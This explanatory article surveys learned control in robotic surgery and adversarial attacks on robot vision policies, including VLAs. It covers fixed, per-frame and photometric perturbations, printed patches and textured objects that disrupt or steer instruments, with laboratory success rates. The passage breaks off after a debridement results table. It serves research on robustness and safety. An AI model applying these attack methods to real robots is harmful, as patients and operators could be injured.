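# Adversarial perturbations to surgical robot vision and the safety of learned control in surgery

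## What does a learned controller do in robotic surgery?

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon works the instruments through a machine instead of holding them. The best-known machine is the da Vinci, from the American company Intuitive Surgical. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, give totals of over 11,000 installed systems and more than 20 million procedures by the end of 2025. In ordinary use, the surgeon's hand movements direct every movement of the da Vinci's instruments.

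Research groups have begun to use neural networks to control some of those movements. Such a network, called a learned policy, takes in what the robot observes, mainly a camera image, and outputs the robot's next movement. Because the movement depends largely on the image, an altered image can send the instrument the wrong way, even when a person would notice nothing or see only what looks like a change in lighting. How much this matters depends on what these policies do and how close they are to being used on patients.

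### The console, the arms and the picture

In a da Vinci operation, motorised arms at the patient's side carry thin instruments through small incisions. One arm holds the endoscope, a narrow tube with a stereo camera. The surgeon sits at a separate console, watching a three-dimensional view from that camera and moving two hand controls. The instrument tips follow the surgeon's hands. This is called teleoperation, and it is usually called telesurgery when the console is in another building or country and connected over a network.

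*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set-up in detail. It uses a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the robot that lets a laboratory's own software drive the arms. The robot has three instrument arms and one camera arm. The operator has only two hands, so one foot pedal readjusts the camera and another works as a clutch. According to *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, changing the viewpoint freezes the instruments, so surgeons keep interrupting their work to look somewhere else.

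In the dVRK experiments of Jin and colleagues, the software represents a movement of one instrument arm as a list of seven numbers, one for each way the arm can move. The arm swings sideways, tilts, and slides in and out; the wrist rolls, pitches and yaws; and the jaws open and close.

Surgeons operating a robot rely mostly on the camera image, because most systems in hospitals return little or no force to their hands (some newer instruments return a little). They judge how hard a grasper is pulling by how the tissue stretches on the screen. A learned policy that works from the camera receives much the same images, and usually no force measurements either.

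### How much the robot does alone

In 2017 Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for surgical robots. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces the idea to the levels used for self-driving cars. Later reviewers have reworded the levels but kept their order. The version below takes level 0 from that paper and the other levels from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a clinical review.

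| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon keeps complete control; the instruments add dexterity |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a specific subtask under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot performs an entire task; the surgeon oversees it and can step in |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention |
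| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates with no human involved |

Surgical robots on the market are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. The thoracic review, which uses the same grading, puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3. That count stops in 2023, but little had changed by April 2026, when *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still placed surgical robots at Level 1, almost entirely dependent on a person steering in real time. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0 instead, but the difference is only in the label, since both papers describe robots that a surgeon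 steers.

Some surgical systems are exceptions, with higher levels of autonomy. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery at level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The paper also assigns level 4 to orthopaedic robots that mill bone to a plan the surgeon has approved. Machines have therefore been removing human tissue "autonomously" for years, but they follow a plan that a person fixed beforehand, and they work on a docked eye or a bone whose position the robot has already registered.

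The level therefore describes how much the human does, not how the robot decides. A bone mill that follows a fixed plan can rank high on the scale even though it has no learned policy for an adversarial image to mislead. A network that only lifts a needle, at Level 2, would be vulnerable to one.

Near-term proposals for learned control mostly aim for a modest level of autonomy. In 2024 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, and Gary Guthart, then chief executive of Intuitive Surgical, proposed the term "augmented dexterity" for robots that perform repetitive subtasks under a surgeon's close supervision. Jin and colleagues, including Goldberg, call it "a more palatable alternative to 'supervised autonomy'". Augmented dexterity is Level 2 by the definitions in the table, although some versions of the scale use "supervised autonomy" as the name for Level 3.

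Two recent projects illustrate the intended role, in which the robot assists a surgeon who stays in charge. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested learned policies on suture following, which means controlling the loose thread while the surgeon sews, and judged such help a feasible target. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* paired one surgeon with an autonomous assistant on phantoms (artificial models of tissue) for tasks such as lifting the liver to expose the gallbladder. It compared the results with those of the same surgeon working with human assistants at three skill levels.

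### A chain of programs, and STAR

The older way to make a robot do part of an operation is to chain separate programs together. One segments the image, labelling which pixels are needle, instrument or tissue. Another works out where those things are in space. A planner chooses a path, and a motion controller follows it. An engineer can inspect what each program passes to the next, so if the robot misses the needle, the engineer can tell from the log whether the vision program put the needle in the wrong place or the planner chose a bad route to it. The drawback is that people must build every program by hand, including its assumptions about what the scene will look like.

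The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known system of this family. It performs anastomosis, stitching two ends of intestine together. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes STAR's design as model-based planning plus a hand-written state machine, which is a fixed list of stages with rules for moving between them. Its endoscope combines near-infrared fluorescence with three-dimensional imaging and tracks markers on the tissue. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, which puts STAR at Level 3, a human approves the plan and the robot then carries it out.

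In January 2022 the team reported that STAR had done this laparoscopically, through small incisions, in a live pig under human supervision. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* calls it a first. The series covered four animals. The main result, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, was that STAR's needle placement, stitch spacing and depth of tissue in each stitch were more consistent than those of expert surgeons in the same controlled setting. However, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in STAR's later tests in living animals, 66.28% of stitches went in correctly at the first attempt.

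STAR also needed a good deal of help from its surroundings. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* lists specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a rigid plan made in advance. Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared it to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route. (He made the comparison while presenting STAR's successor, so he had reason to draw the contrast sharply.)

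STAR remains the most cited demonstration of autonomous soft-tissue surgery in living animals, but its control came from explicit planning. Its results in pigs therefore provide very little evidence about how an end-to-end network would behave in a pig.

### Learning by copying

An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with a single network that maps pixels and joint positions directly to joint movements. No intermediate stage gives the needle's position as a number that somebody could check. But the system needs no markers or hand-written list of stages, and it can in principle cope with scenes that nobody described in code.

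Researchers usually build such a policy by imitation learning, training it to reproduce a human demonstrator's actions. In Jin and colleagues' description, a person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while the computer records a dataset D of pairs (o, a). Each observation o = (i, p) consists of a camera image i and the robot's proprioception p, its own measurements of its joint positions. The action a is what the demonstrator did at that moment. Training adjusts the network's weights θ until the policy's output π_θ(o) is as close as possible to a across the dataset. The weights then stay fixed. In use, the robot observes o_t at time t, computes a_t = π_θ(o_t), moves accordingly, and observes again.

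The training datasets are small by the standards of modern machine learning. An experienced operator gave 80 demonstrations of debridement (removing dead tissue from a wound), using bits of foam on a soft phantom, and 100 demonstrations of pushing a suturing needle into a phantom. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels and came from a camera mounted beside the scene, not from an endoscope. The policy received the instrument's position from joint measurements but had only the images to locate the tissue.

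A policy that learns by copying demonstrations trains on the states that a competent person gets into. If it drifts slightly off course, it soon sees views unlike its training data, called out-of-distribution views. Its output there can be poor, which takes the robot further off course. Long procedures make this worse. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 84% of the time. At 95% per step, it would fail more than half the time.

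There are two common ways to reduce compounding errors. The policy can predict a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, instead of a single movement, so that it makes fewer decisions and has fewer chances to add to an earlier error. A person can also demonstrate recovery by deliberately putting the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showing how to get out of it.

Neither remedy changes the basic training objective, which rewards resemblance to the demonstrator. That objective has no term for bleeding, force on tissue or harm. A policy that avoids a blood vessel does so because the demonstrators avoided vessels in similar images.

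### ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0

Most of the laboratory evidence on attacks comes from three designs that Jin and colleagues tested. Each takes in images and joint positions and outputs a chunk of joint movements.

The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to read the image and the joint positions and produce a whole chunk of actions in one pass. Implementations often let successive chunks overlap and average the overlapping actions, which smooths the motion. ACT is fairly small, and a laboratory can train it from scratch on its own demonstrations.

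Diffusion Policy adapts its method from image generators. It starts with a chunk of random movements and removes the randomness step by step, guided by the current observation, until a plausible motion is left. This helps when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may aim for the middle, whereas a diffusion model tends to produce a motion to one side. The drawback is that each decision takes several passes through the network.

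Physical Intelligence's π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). It builds on a network already trained on images and text, so it accepts a written instruction alongside the camera view. Its developers train it on data from many kinds of robot before anyone adapts it to a particular job. It produces its chunk of movements by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, in which the network learns which way to adjust random numbers to turn them into a sensible movement.

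Larger models have not performed better in surgery so far. In the debridement task without tampering, ACT and Diffusion Policy each succeeded in 90% of trials and π0 in 70%, but with ten trials per condition, that gap could easily be due to chance. Firmer evidence comes from SutureBot, a laboratory benchmark for autonomous suturing. As Nelson and colleagues recount, several general-purpose VLAs, including π0, did significantly worse there than an ACT policy trained only on SutureBot's data. They attribute this to the general-purpose models' training on household and factory objects, which prepares them poorly for wet, deformable tissue seen through an endoscope, where many actions are irreversible.

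### SRT-H and its eight gallbladders

The strongest published result for a learned policy in surgery is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (Kim, Chen et al., *Science Robotics*, July 2025). *SRT-H* reports a 100% success rate on eight ex vivo gallbladders the system had not seen before, "operating fully autonomously without human intervention". The gallbladders came from dead pigs and lay on a bench.

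The system has two layers, and both learn by imitation. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that every three seconds a high-level network takes the five most recent endoscope frames and outputs a plain-language instruction ("grab gallbladder"), a flag for whether a correction is needed, and, if so, a corrective instruction such as moving the right arm to the right. The flag determines which instruction goes to the low-level network, which combines it with views from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments to generate roughly the next two seconds of motion. The high-level network chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time, and chose the right correction from 18 kinds 70% of the time.

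The controller's task was the clipping and cutting phase of a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. In this phase, the surgeon must clip the cystic duct and the cystic artery, the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, before cutting them. Hansen and colleagues, who published the training data, divide the phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on each tube and makes one cut, returning the instrument to a home position after every clip or cut.

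The training set is large for this field, with over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. The team used clips with the latch disabled and scissors that did not fully close, so that they could reuse the same duct many times. Two research assistants without clinical qualifications performed the demonstrations after training by a surgical resident.

The 100% figure means that the robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight specimens, 136 in a row, with no person taking over the controls. It still made mistakes, and ZME Science, a news site, reports about six self-corrections per procedure. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows some of them on video: a clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, another overshoots, a grasper misses the gallbladder, and each time the high-level network issues a correction. The page describes built-in recovery as a crucial step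 towards reliability in long procedures. That is fair, since small failure rates add up quickly over 17 steps, but recovery only helps if the robot can undo the mistake.

A good deal also lay outside the test:

- People did the dissection. In the training specimens a human had already freed the duct and the artery and made both clearly visible, and the 17 tasks begin after that point.
- People loaded the clips and changed the tools, while the robot paused for them. A nurse would normally do this, so it is a fair division of labour, but "without human intervention" needs that footnote.
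- Awkward anatomy was missing from the training data. Hansen and colleagues discarded about 10% of specimens because the tubes crossed or branched. A patient with a branching artery still needs the operation.
- During data collection a third arm held the organ nearly vertical, a rack supported it from below, and the endoscope stayed still.
- The tissue did not bleed or breathe. The team did add red dye to imitate blood, which the policy had not met in training, and it still performed well.

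In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less, and more smoothly, than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, so they could work on the same tissue.

The sample is also small. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 31% per specimen, because a system that succeeds 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. SRT-H shows that a learned policy can complete a long surgical phase on real tissue, but eight trials provide almost no information about how often the policy would fail in an operation that surgeons in the United States perform some 700,000 times a year.

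### More data, and how near this is to patients

The obvious next step is to collect more data, and Open-H-Embodiment (Nelson et al.) pools 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions. It contains 780 hours of video synchronized with recorded robot movements, across 20 robot platforms. The standard collection of surgical manipulation data for over a decade held three hours. The new data range from simulation to live clinical procedures, though recording a surgeon during a live procedure is very different from letting a network control the robot.

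With this dataset they trained GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for medical robots. On a suturing benchmark, it finished the whole task in 25% of trials, while none of the other models they tested ever finished it. On a 29-step suturing sequence on ex vivo tissue, its average success was 64%, which appears to be an average over the steps, not the rate of finishing all 29. The developers ran these tests on their own model. The results suggest that surgical data helps a great deal, but that the best model on the benchmark in 2026 still failed in most trials.

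The openness has another side. Jin and colleagues point out that published datasets and policy weights also give an attacker more to work with.

Jin and colleagues state that learned policies are "not yet in clinical deployment". The closest result in this literature, cited by Nelson and colleagues, used robot learning to perform tissue retraction and gauze packing in a living body. They add that current models remain fragile and fail when a procedure differs from what they were trained on. The lack of clinical deployment does not rule out a first cautious trial in a person somewhere, and the field could reach patients soon, given how fast it moved from foam blocks to whole gallbladder phases. But the documented results for learned control described here come from phantoms, excised animal tissue and, in that one instance, living tissue, and none comes from treating a patient.

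## How can a small change in an image alter a robot's movement?

A learned policy processes its camera images with the same kind of neural network that labels photographs. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a carefully chosen change to a photograph can make such a network mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network recognised correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. In one set of examples, the altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals, but the network labelled all of them as ostriches.

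Random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Some of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including networks trained from scratch on different pictures.

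A policy outputs numbers that set the robot's movement, so any change to the image can shift that movement a little. The size and direction of the shift are what matter. With a classifier, which chooses from a list of labels, a change to the image has no effect on the answer until it pushes the image over the boundary between two labels.

The policy receives a camera image i and joint readings p, and outputs the movement π_θ(i, p). An attacker who can alter only the image adds a perturbation δ to it, and the robot carries out π_θ(i + δ, p) instead. In a disruptive attack, the attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the distance between this movement and the correct movement a, ‖π_θ(i + δ, p) − a‖. In a steering attack, the attacker picks a target movement a* and looks for the δ that minimizes ‖π_θ(i + δ, p) − a*‖.

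### What counts as a small change

An attacker with no limit on δ could replace the whole picture, so δ is usually restricted to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single value in the image may change by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their argument for this limit on how computers store pictures. An ordinary 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore differences of that size too. With ε at 0.007, they changed the label that a well-known network gave a photograph.

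Researchers choose ε themselves, and some choose large values. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated robot arms with ε at 0.0625, or 16 of the 256 brightness levels. They describe their perturbations as barely perceptible at the low end of the range they tried and increasingly visible at higher values. A claim that an attack is "imperceptible" is therefore hard to judge without knowing ε.

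The attacker can compute a new δ for every frame. This fits the perturbation to the current image, but it takes heavy computation and access to the model while the robot is working. The attacker can instead compute one fixed δ beforehand and add it to every frame. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern could change an image classifier's labels for most natural images, and that the same pattern also worked on other networks. A fixed pattern is more practical for attacking a moving robot because the attacker finishes the heavy computation before the robot starts.

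An adversarial patch replaces the pixels in one region of the image. The region's area is limited, but its pixels can take any value. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) write the altered image as (1 − M) ⊙ i + M ⊙ δ, where i is the original image, δ is the patch, the mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker can print the patch and put it in front of the camera without touching the video signal. Anybody in the room can see it, but they may mistake it for a sticker or a label.

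The pixel-wise limit doesn't suit photometric perturbations, which change the brightness, contrast or gamma of the whole image. A simple version replaces each pixel value i with c·i^γ + b, where c sets the contrast, γ the gamma and b the brightness. Setting b to 0.1 changes almost every value by more than Kalra and colleagues allowed, but the image just looks more brightly lit. The limits therefore have to apply to c, γ and b directly. Choosing three numbers gives an attacker far less freedom than changing every pixel separately, but the attacker can still find a harmful setting by trial and error. Photometric changes may also cause harm without an attacker. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which brightness changes, among other disturbances, made robot policies markedly less accurate.

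### The arithmetic of 150,528 small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference between adversarial and random changes with a linear model, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size in Jin and colleagues' surgical experiments. With three colour values per pixel, it has n = 150,528 values. Suppose that one part of the robot's movement, say the sideways swing of the arm, is a weighted sum of them:

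y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose also that all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative. If every value changes by ε in a pattern that matches the signs of the weights, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every term shifts y in the same direction and the total shift is εmn. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) total is only εm√n. The matched pattern therefore moves the output √n times as far, or about 388 times, even though both patterns change every value by the same amount. If the random pattern moved the instrument by a hundredth of a millimetre, the matched one would move it almost 4 mm.

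The attacker does best when all the weights are equal in size. In general, the ratio is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so it drops when a few pixels carry most of the weight. If only 1% of the values mattered, it would be about 39. If all the weights had the same sign, the matched pattern would brighten or darken the whole picture uniformly, which is a photometric perturbation.

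The effect is easy to reproduce in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a perturbation matched to the model raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was large (ε = 0.25), but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

Deep networks are not linear, and the weights that matter change from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are still linear enough over short distances for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*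 (2023) reports no consensus on the cause of adversarial vulnerability, and theoretical work has continued with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The example also has only one output, while a dVRK arm has seven, each with its own weights. A single perturbation usually cannot match the signs of all seven sets of weights at once, so steering the whole arm precisely should be harder than pushing it off course in some way. The figure of 388 is a ratio, so it can't be used to tell whether the larger shift is big enough to matter.

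For deep networks, testing with random noise also reveals little about the worst case. In Kalra and colleagues' hardest simulated task, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 96% of trials, both with clean images and with random noise that changed each image value by up to 0.0625. A perturbation within the same limit, but computed from the policy's weights, reduced the success rate to 1%.

### How errors build up as the robot moves

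When a photo classifier makes a mistake, the damage ends with the wrong label. In a robot, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, point out, errors of perception pass on into planning and control. The movement also changes what the camera records next. If s_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, and T is the rule by which the world responds to a movement, then an attacked robot follows

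â_t = π_θ(i_t + δ, p_t) and s_{t+1} = T(s_t, â_t)

and the next image i_{t+1} comes from the new, already wrong, state.

How far the instrument drifts depends heavily on how the policy responds to errors. In a made-up example, suppose a perturbation adds 0.1 mm of error in the same direction to every movement. If nothing corrects it, the instrument is 10 mm off after 100 movements. Errors of the same size in random directions along a line would typically leave it about 1 mm off, because they partly cancel, as in the pixel example, but over time instead of across the image. If the policy removes a tenth of the existing offset with each movement, the error never exceeds 1 mm. But if the unfamiliar views make the policy worse, so that each movement enlarges the existing offset by 2%, the instrument ends up about 31 mm off.

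The robot also relies on the camera to correct its movements. If a perturbation makes the target appear 5 mm to the left, even a policy with excellent feedback will steer to that false position and stay there.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), in simulation. They designed a patch from the opening frames of a task and left it in place for the rest. In the longest tasks, the first movement after the patch appeared was mostly 30 to 60 degrees off its normal direction. The robot could often correct small deviations before the end of short, tightly constrained tasks, but in long tasks the deviations accumulated and it frequently ran out of time.

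Accumulation of error is a plausible mechanism, but their failure rates do not demonstrate it. The rate was higher on the long tasks (89%) than on the short spatial ones (72%), as this account would suggest, but both rates include attempts that would have failed without the patch. In separate tests in *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA models trained for the same two groups of tasks failed 45% of the time on the long tasks and 16% on the short ones with no patch. Compared with those baselines, the patch added more failures on the short tasks than on the long ones.

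A policy that carries out several movements from an action chunk before it processes another image cannot react to anything in between. If it produces one second of motion from a false image, the instrument follows a wrong path for that full second, even if the next frame is clean. But frames that arrive during the chunk have no effect, so an attacker who can alter only a few frames has to alter the ones the policy processes. Averaging overlapping chunks, as some versions of ACT do, weakens the effect of a single bad frame but helps little against a fixed perturbation, which biases every chunk.

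### Why correct joint readings may not help

Most attacks on images leave the robot's joint readings untouched, but these readings are usually no help in detecting an altered image because they describe the robot and not its surroundings. If an altered image shifts the apparent position of a piece of tissue by 5 mm, the joint readings are still consistent with the false position.

Sometimes the image conflicts with the joint readings, for instance when it makes the arm appear in the wrong place. Ordinary imitation learning doesn't teach the policy to detect this conflict. The image and the readings always agreed in the demonstrations, so the policy never had to learn which to rely on. Kalra and colleagues gave their policies correct joint readings throughout, and most of them still failed.

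Fu and colleagues go further and argue that a VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. They designed a patch that resembles a robot arm and suppresses the model's response to the real one. The patch worked very well on some models. Even a plain picture of a robot arm raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16% to 66%, but on the same tasks it raised the rate for UniVLA, a model of another design, only from 2.4% to 4.8%. The claim that a VLA must find its arm first is therefore too strong. As Fu and colleagues describe them, these models also work from an image and an instruction alone, so the experiment can't show how much good joint readings would have helped.

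### Tests on imitation policies in simulation

Researchers have tested these ideas far more on general-purpose robot arms than on surgical ones. The arms handled objects such as cubes, cans and bottles, with no tissue or surgical phantoms. The clearest comparison of different policies is Kalra and colleagues' study, done entirely in simulation. Its main attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knew the policy's weights. For each policy, the researchers computed one fixed perturbation per task and added it to the images from both cameras.

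The three tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can from one bin to another, and fitting a square nut over a rod. The table gives the success rate over 150 trials, first without the perturbation and then with it.

| Policy | Cube | Can | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning (imitates by direct regression) | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (adds a memory of earlier images) | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
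| Implicit behaviour cloning (scores candidate movements) | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET (a transformer that picks from learned movement codes) | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Kalra and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of at least 65% in average success on every task. That is correct as an average over the five policies, but implicit behaviour cloning was an exception. Its success rate barely changed on the cube, and it almost never succeeded on the other two tasks even before the attack, so those two results can't be used to judge its robustness. For the other four policies, success under attack depended heavily on the task. Lifting a cube leaves room for error, and two of them still managed it more than 40% of the time. Fitting the nut leaves very little room, and all four failed almost every time. Surgical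 work with a needle or a clip is presumably closer to the nut than to the cube, though the study didn't test that.

An attacker who lacks a policy's weights can still compute a perturbation on a different policy and try it on the target, which is called a transferred attack. These attacks had mixed results. On the can task, a perturbation made for Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise of the same size. On the nut task, a perturbation made for plain behaviour cloning left Diffusion Policy with a 93% success rate.

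The paper reports that transferred attacks reduced success on the cube task by up to 88%. That figure comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. But random noise alone reduced it to 41%, so more than half of the drop could be produced without a designed perturbation. When the attacker knew the type of policy but not its weights, Diffusion Policy still lifted the cube in 97% of trials and VQ-BET in all of them.

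### Printed objects and patches in front of real robots

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, covered a ball of 3 cm radius with an optimised texture and used it to attack two vision-language-action models, π0 and RDT, on 13 simulated tasks. For each test they placed the ball at random in the robot's workspace, in view of at least two cameras. The average success rate fell by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the scene was tidy or cluttered. In the cluttered scenes it fell from roughly a third to about 2%. When the ball was in view of only one camera, the rate fell by 14 to 19 points.

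The team then printed the ball and put it in front of a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, RDT's average success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. Yang and colleagues do not state how many physical trials these averages are based on.

The researchers developed the texture in simulation by repeatedly querying the two models they attacked, which took about a week of computing for each combination of model and task. They used only the models' outputs, never their weights, so the attack was not white-box. It was also not transferred from other models, although the texture did carry over from simulated objects to real ones.

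The study reports no test with a plain ball, which is a serious gap because any unfamiliar object on the table might disrupt a policy or get in the robot's way. Clutter and changed lighting, with no ball present, cut π0's average success in simulation from about 75% to 35%. Part of the effect may therefore come from the ball's presence rather than its texture.

Wang and colleagues report firmer numbers from a physical test. They printed an 18 by 18 cm patch, mounted it facing the overhead camera of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA, and ran 50 trials per condition. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The attack needed some information from inside the model. They too report no comparison with a blank or randomly coloured patch of the same size, although such a patch seems unlikely to cause drops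 of 60 and 50 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues compared their arm-like patch with a random-noise patch, but only in simulation. They designed the arm-like patch, which covered 5% of the image, on one OpenVLA model and tried it on eleven others. The original model failed every time. The others failed 61.6% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for random noise. But three of the eleven were also OpenVLA models and failed almost every time. The other eight failed about 47% of the time on average, compared with about 7% without a patch. Their failure rates also differed by design, ranging from 25% to 100% for the four UniVLA models and from 12% to 28% for the four CronusVLA models.

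An attacker may also have access to only part of a model. Xu and colleagues' method needs only the weights of the encoders, which turn the image and the instruction into internal features. Developers often build on a published network, as π0's developers did, so an attacker might have a close copy of the encoders even if the rest of the policy is secret. The copy would be less close if the developers had retrained the encoders heavily.

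## What happened when learned surgical policies were attacked in the laboratory?

Most of what is known about adversarial attacks on learned surgical policies comes from one study by Jin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and KTH in Stockholm, released in June 2026 and since revised. They attacked three policies on a real dVRK in 620 trials (560 in the first version), all using a phantom. The attacks usually made the robot fail at its task. It is much less clear from the data whether an attacker can also choose what the robot does instead.

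### Two tasks, ten trials at a time

In the debridement task, the researchers placed a soft foam cube at random on a flesh-like phantom, and the robot had to grasp the cube and move it into a container. In the suturing task, the robot had to push a surgical needle into a soft phantom with a raised wound, but it did not have to complete the stitch.

For each task, Jin and colleagues trained an ACT policy, a Diffusion Policy and π0. They then ran each policy ten times under each of eight conditions: unaltered images, images with random noise, and six attacks that used three kinds of perturbation, each with two aims.

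The 620 trials are spread across many conditions, so each success rate rests on only ten trials. Testing three policies on two tasks under eight conditions, with ten repeats each, took 480 trials. Another 80 tested whether an attack made for one policy or task works on another. The last 60 first appeared in the revision, which also added tests of defences, so they probably belong to those tests.

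### What the attacker knew and could change

Jin and colleagues studied white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the policy's weights and, depending on the attack, also has the training data, the live camera images or both. They assume the attacker can already alter the video stream but nothing else. The joint readings stay correct, and the attacker cannot send commands to the robot or modify its controller.

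Jin and colleagues defined both aims relative to a, the action the policy would have produced from the clean image. A disruptive attack pushed the robot away from a, and a steering attack steered it toward a + b, where b is an offset the attacker chose. For example, b could be zero for six of the arm's seven movements and positive for the wrist pitch. The robot would then continue its task with the wrist bent further than it should be.

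The researchers compared three ways of altering the images. The similarity scores in the table come from the debridement task and use SSIM, a standard measure on which identical images score 1.

| | Fixed perturbation | Per-frame perturbation | Photometric perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker makes it | Computes one pattern beforehand and adds it to every image | Computes a new pattern for each image while the robot works | Trains a small network beforehand, which then alters each image |
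| What the attacker needs | Weights and training data | Weights and live images | Weights, training data and live images |
| Limit on the change | A maximum size | A maximum size | A penalty for looking unlike a natural change of lighting |
| Time per image | 0.1 ms | 84 ms to 5 s | 4 to 14 ms |
| Similarity to the clean image | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.90 |

The per-frame perturbation took less than a tenth of a second per image to compute against ACT, but more than three seconds against π0 and up to five against Diffusion Policy. With the latter two, the image is out of date before the perturbation is ready unless the robot waits. Their per-frame results are therefore best read as showing how badly these policies can fail in principle, and are poor evidence about an attack on a robot working at normal speed.

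The photometric perturbation has no fixed limit on its size. Training penalizes the attacker's network when its output differs from a plausible change in brightness, contrast or gamma. The penalty discourages other kinds of change but doesn't rule them out, so the network can add some finer detail to the lighting change. This gives it more freedom than an attacker who can only choose one value each for brightness, contrast and gamma across the whole image.

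It also changed the picture a good deal more than the other two did. In the disruptive attack on Diffusion Policy, the similarity score dropped to 0.68. The change was steady, however. Consecutive altered frames scored nearly 0.99 for similarity to each other, so the picture would have looked different but would not have flickered much. (The revision also covers how quickly human observers noticed the attacks.)

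### How often the policies failed

This table gives the number of successes in ten debridement trials.

| Images the policy received | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Disruptive, fixed | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Disruptive, per-frame | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disruptive, photometric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, fixed | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Steering, per-frame | 2 | 0 | 0 |
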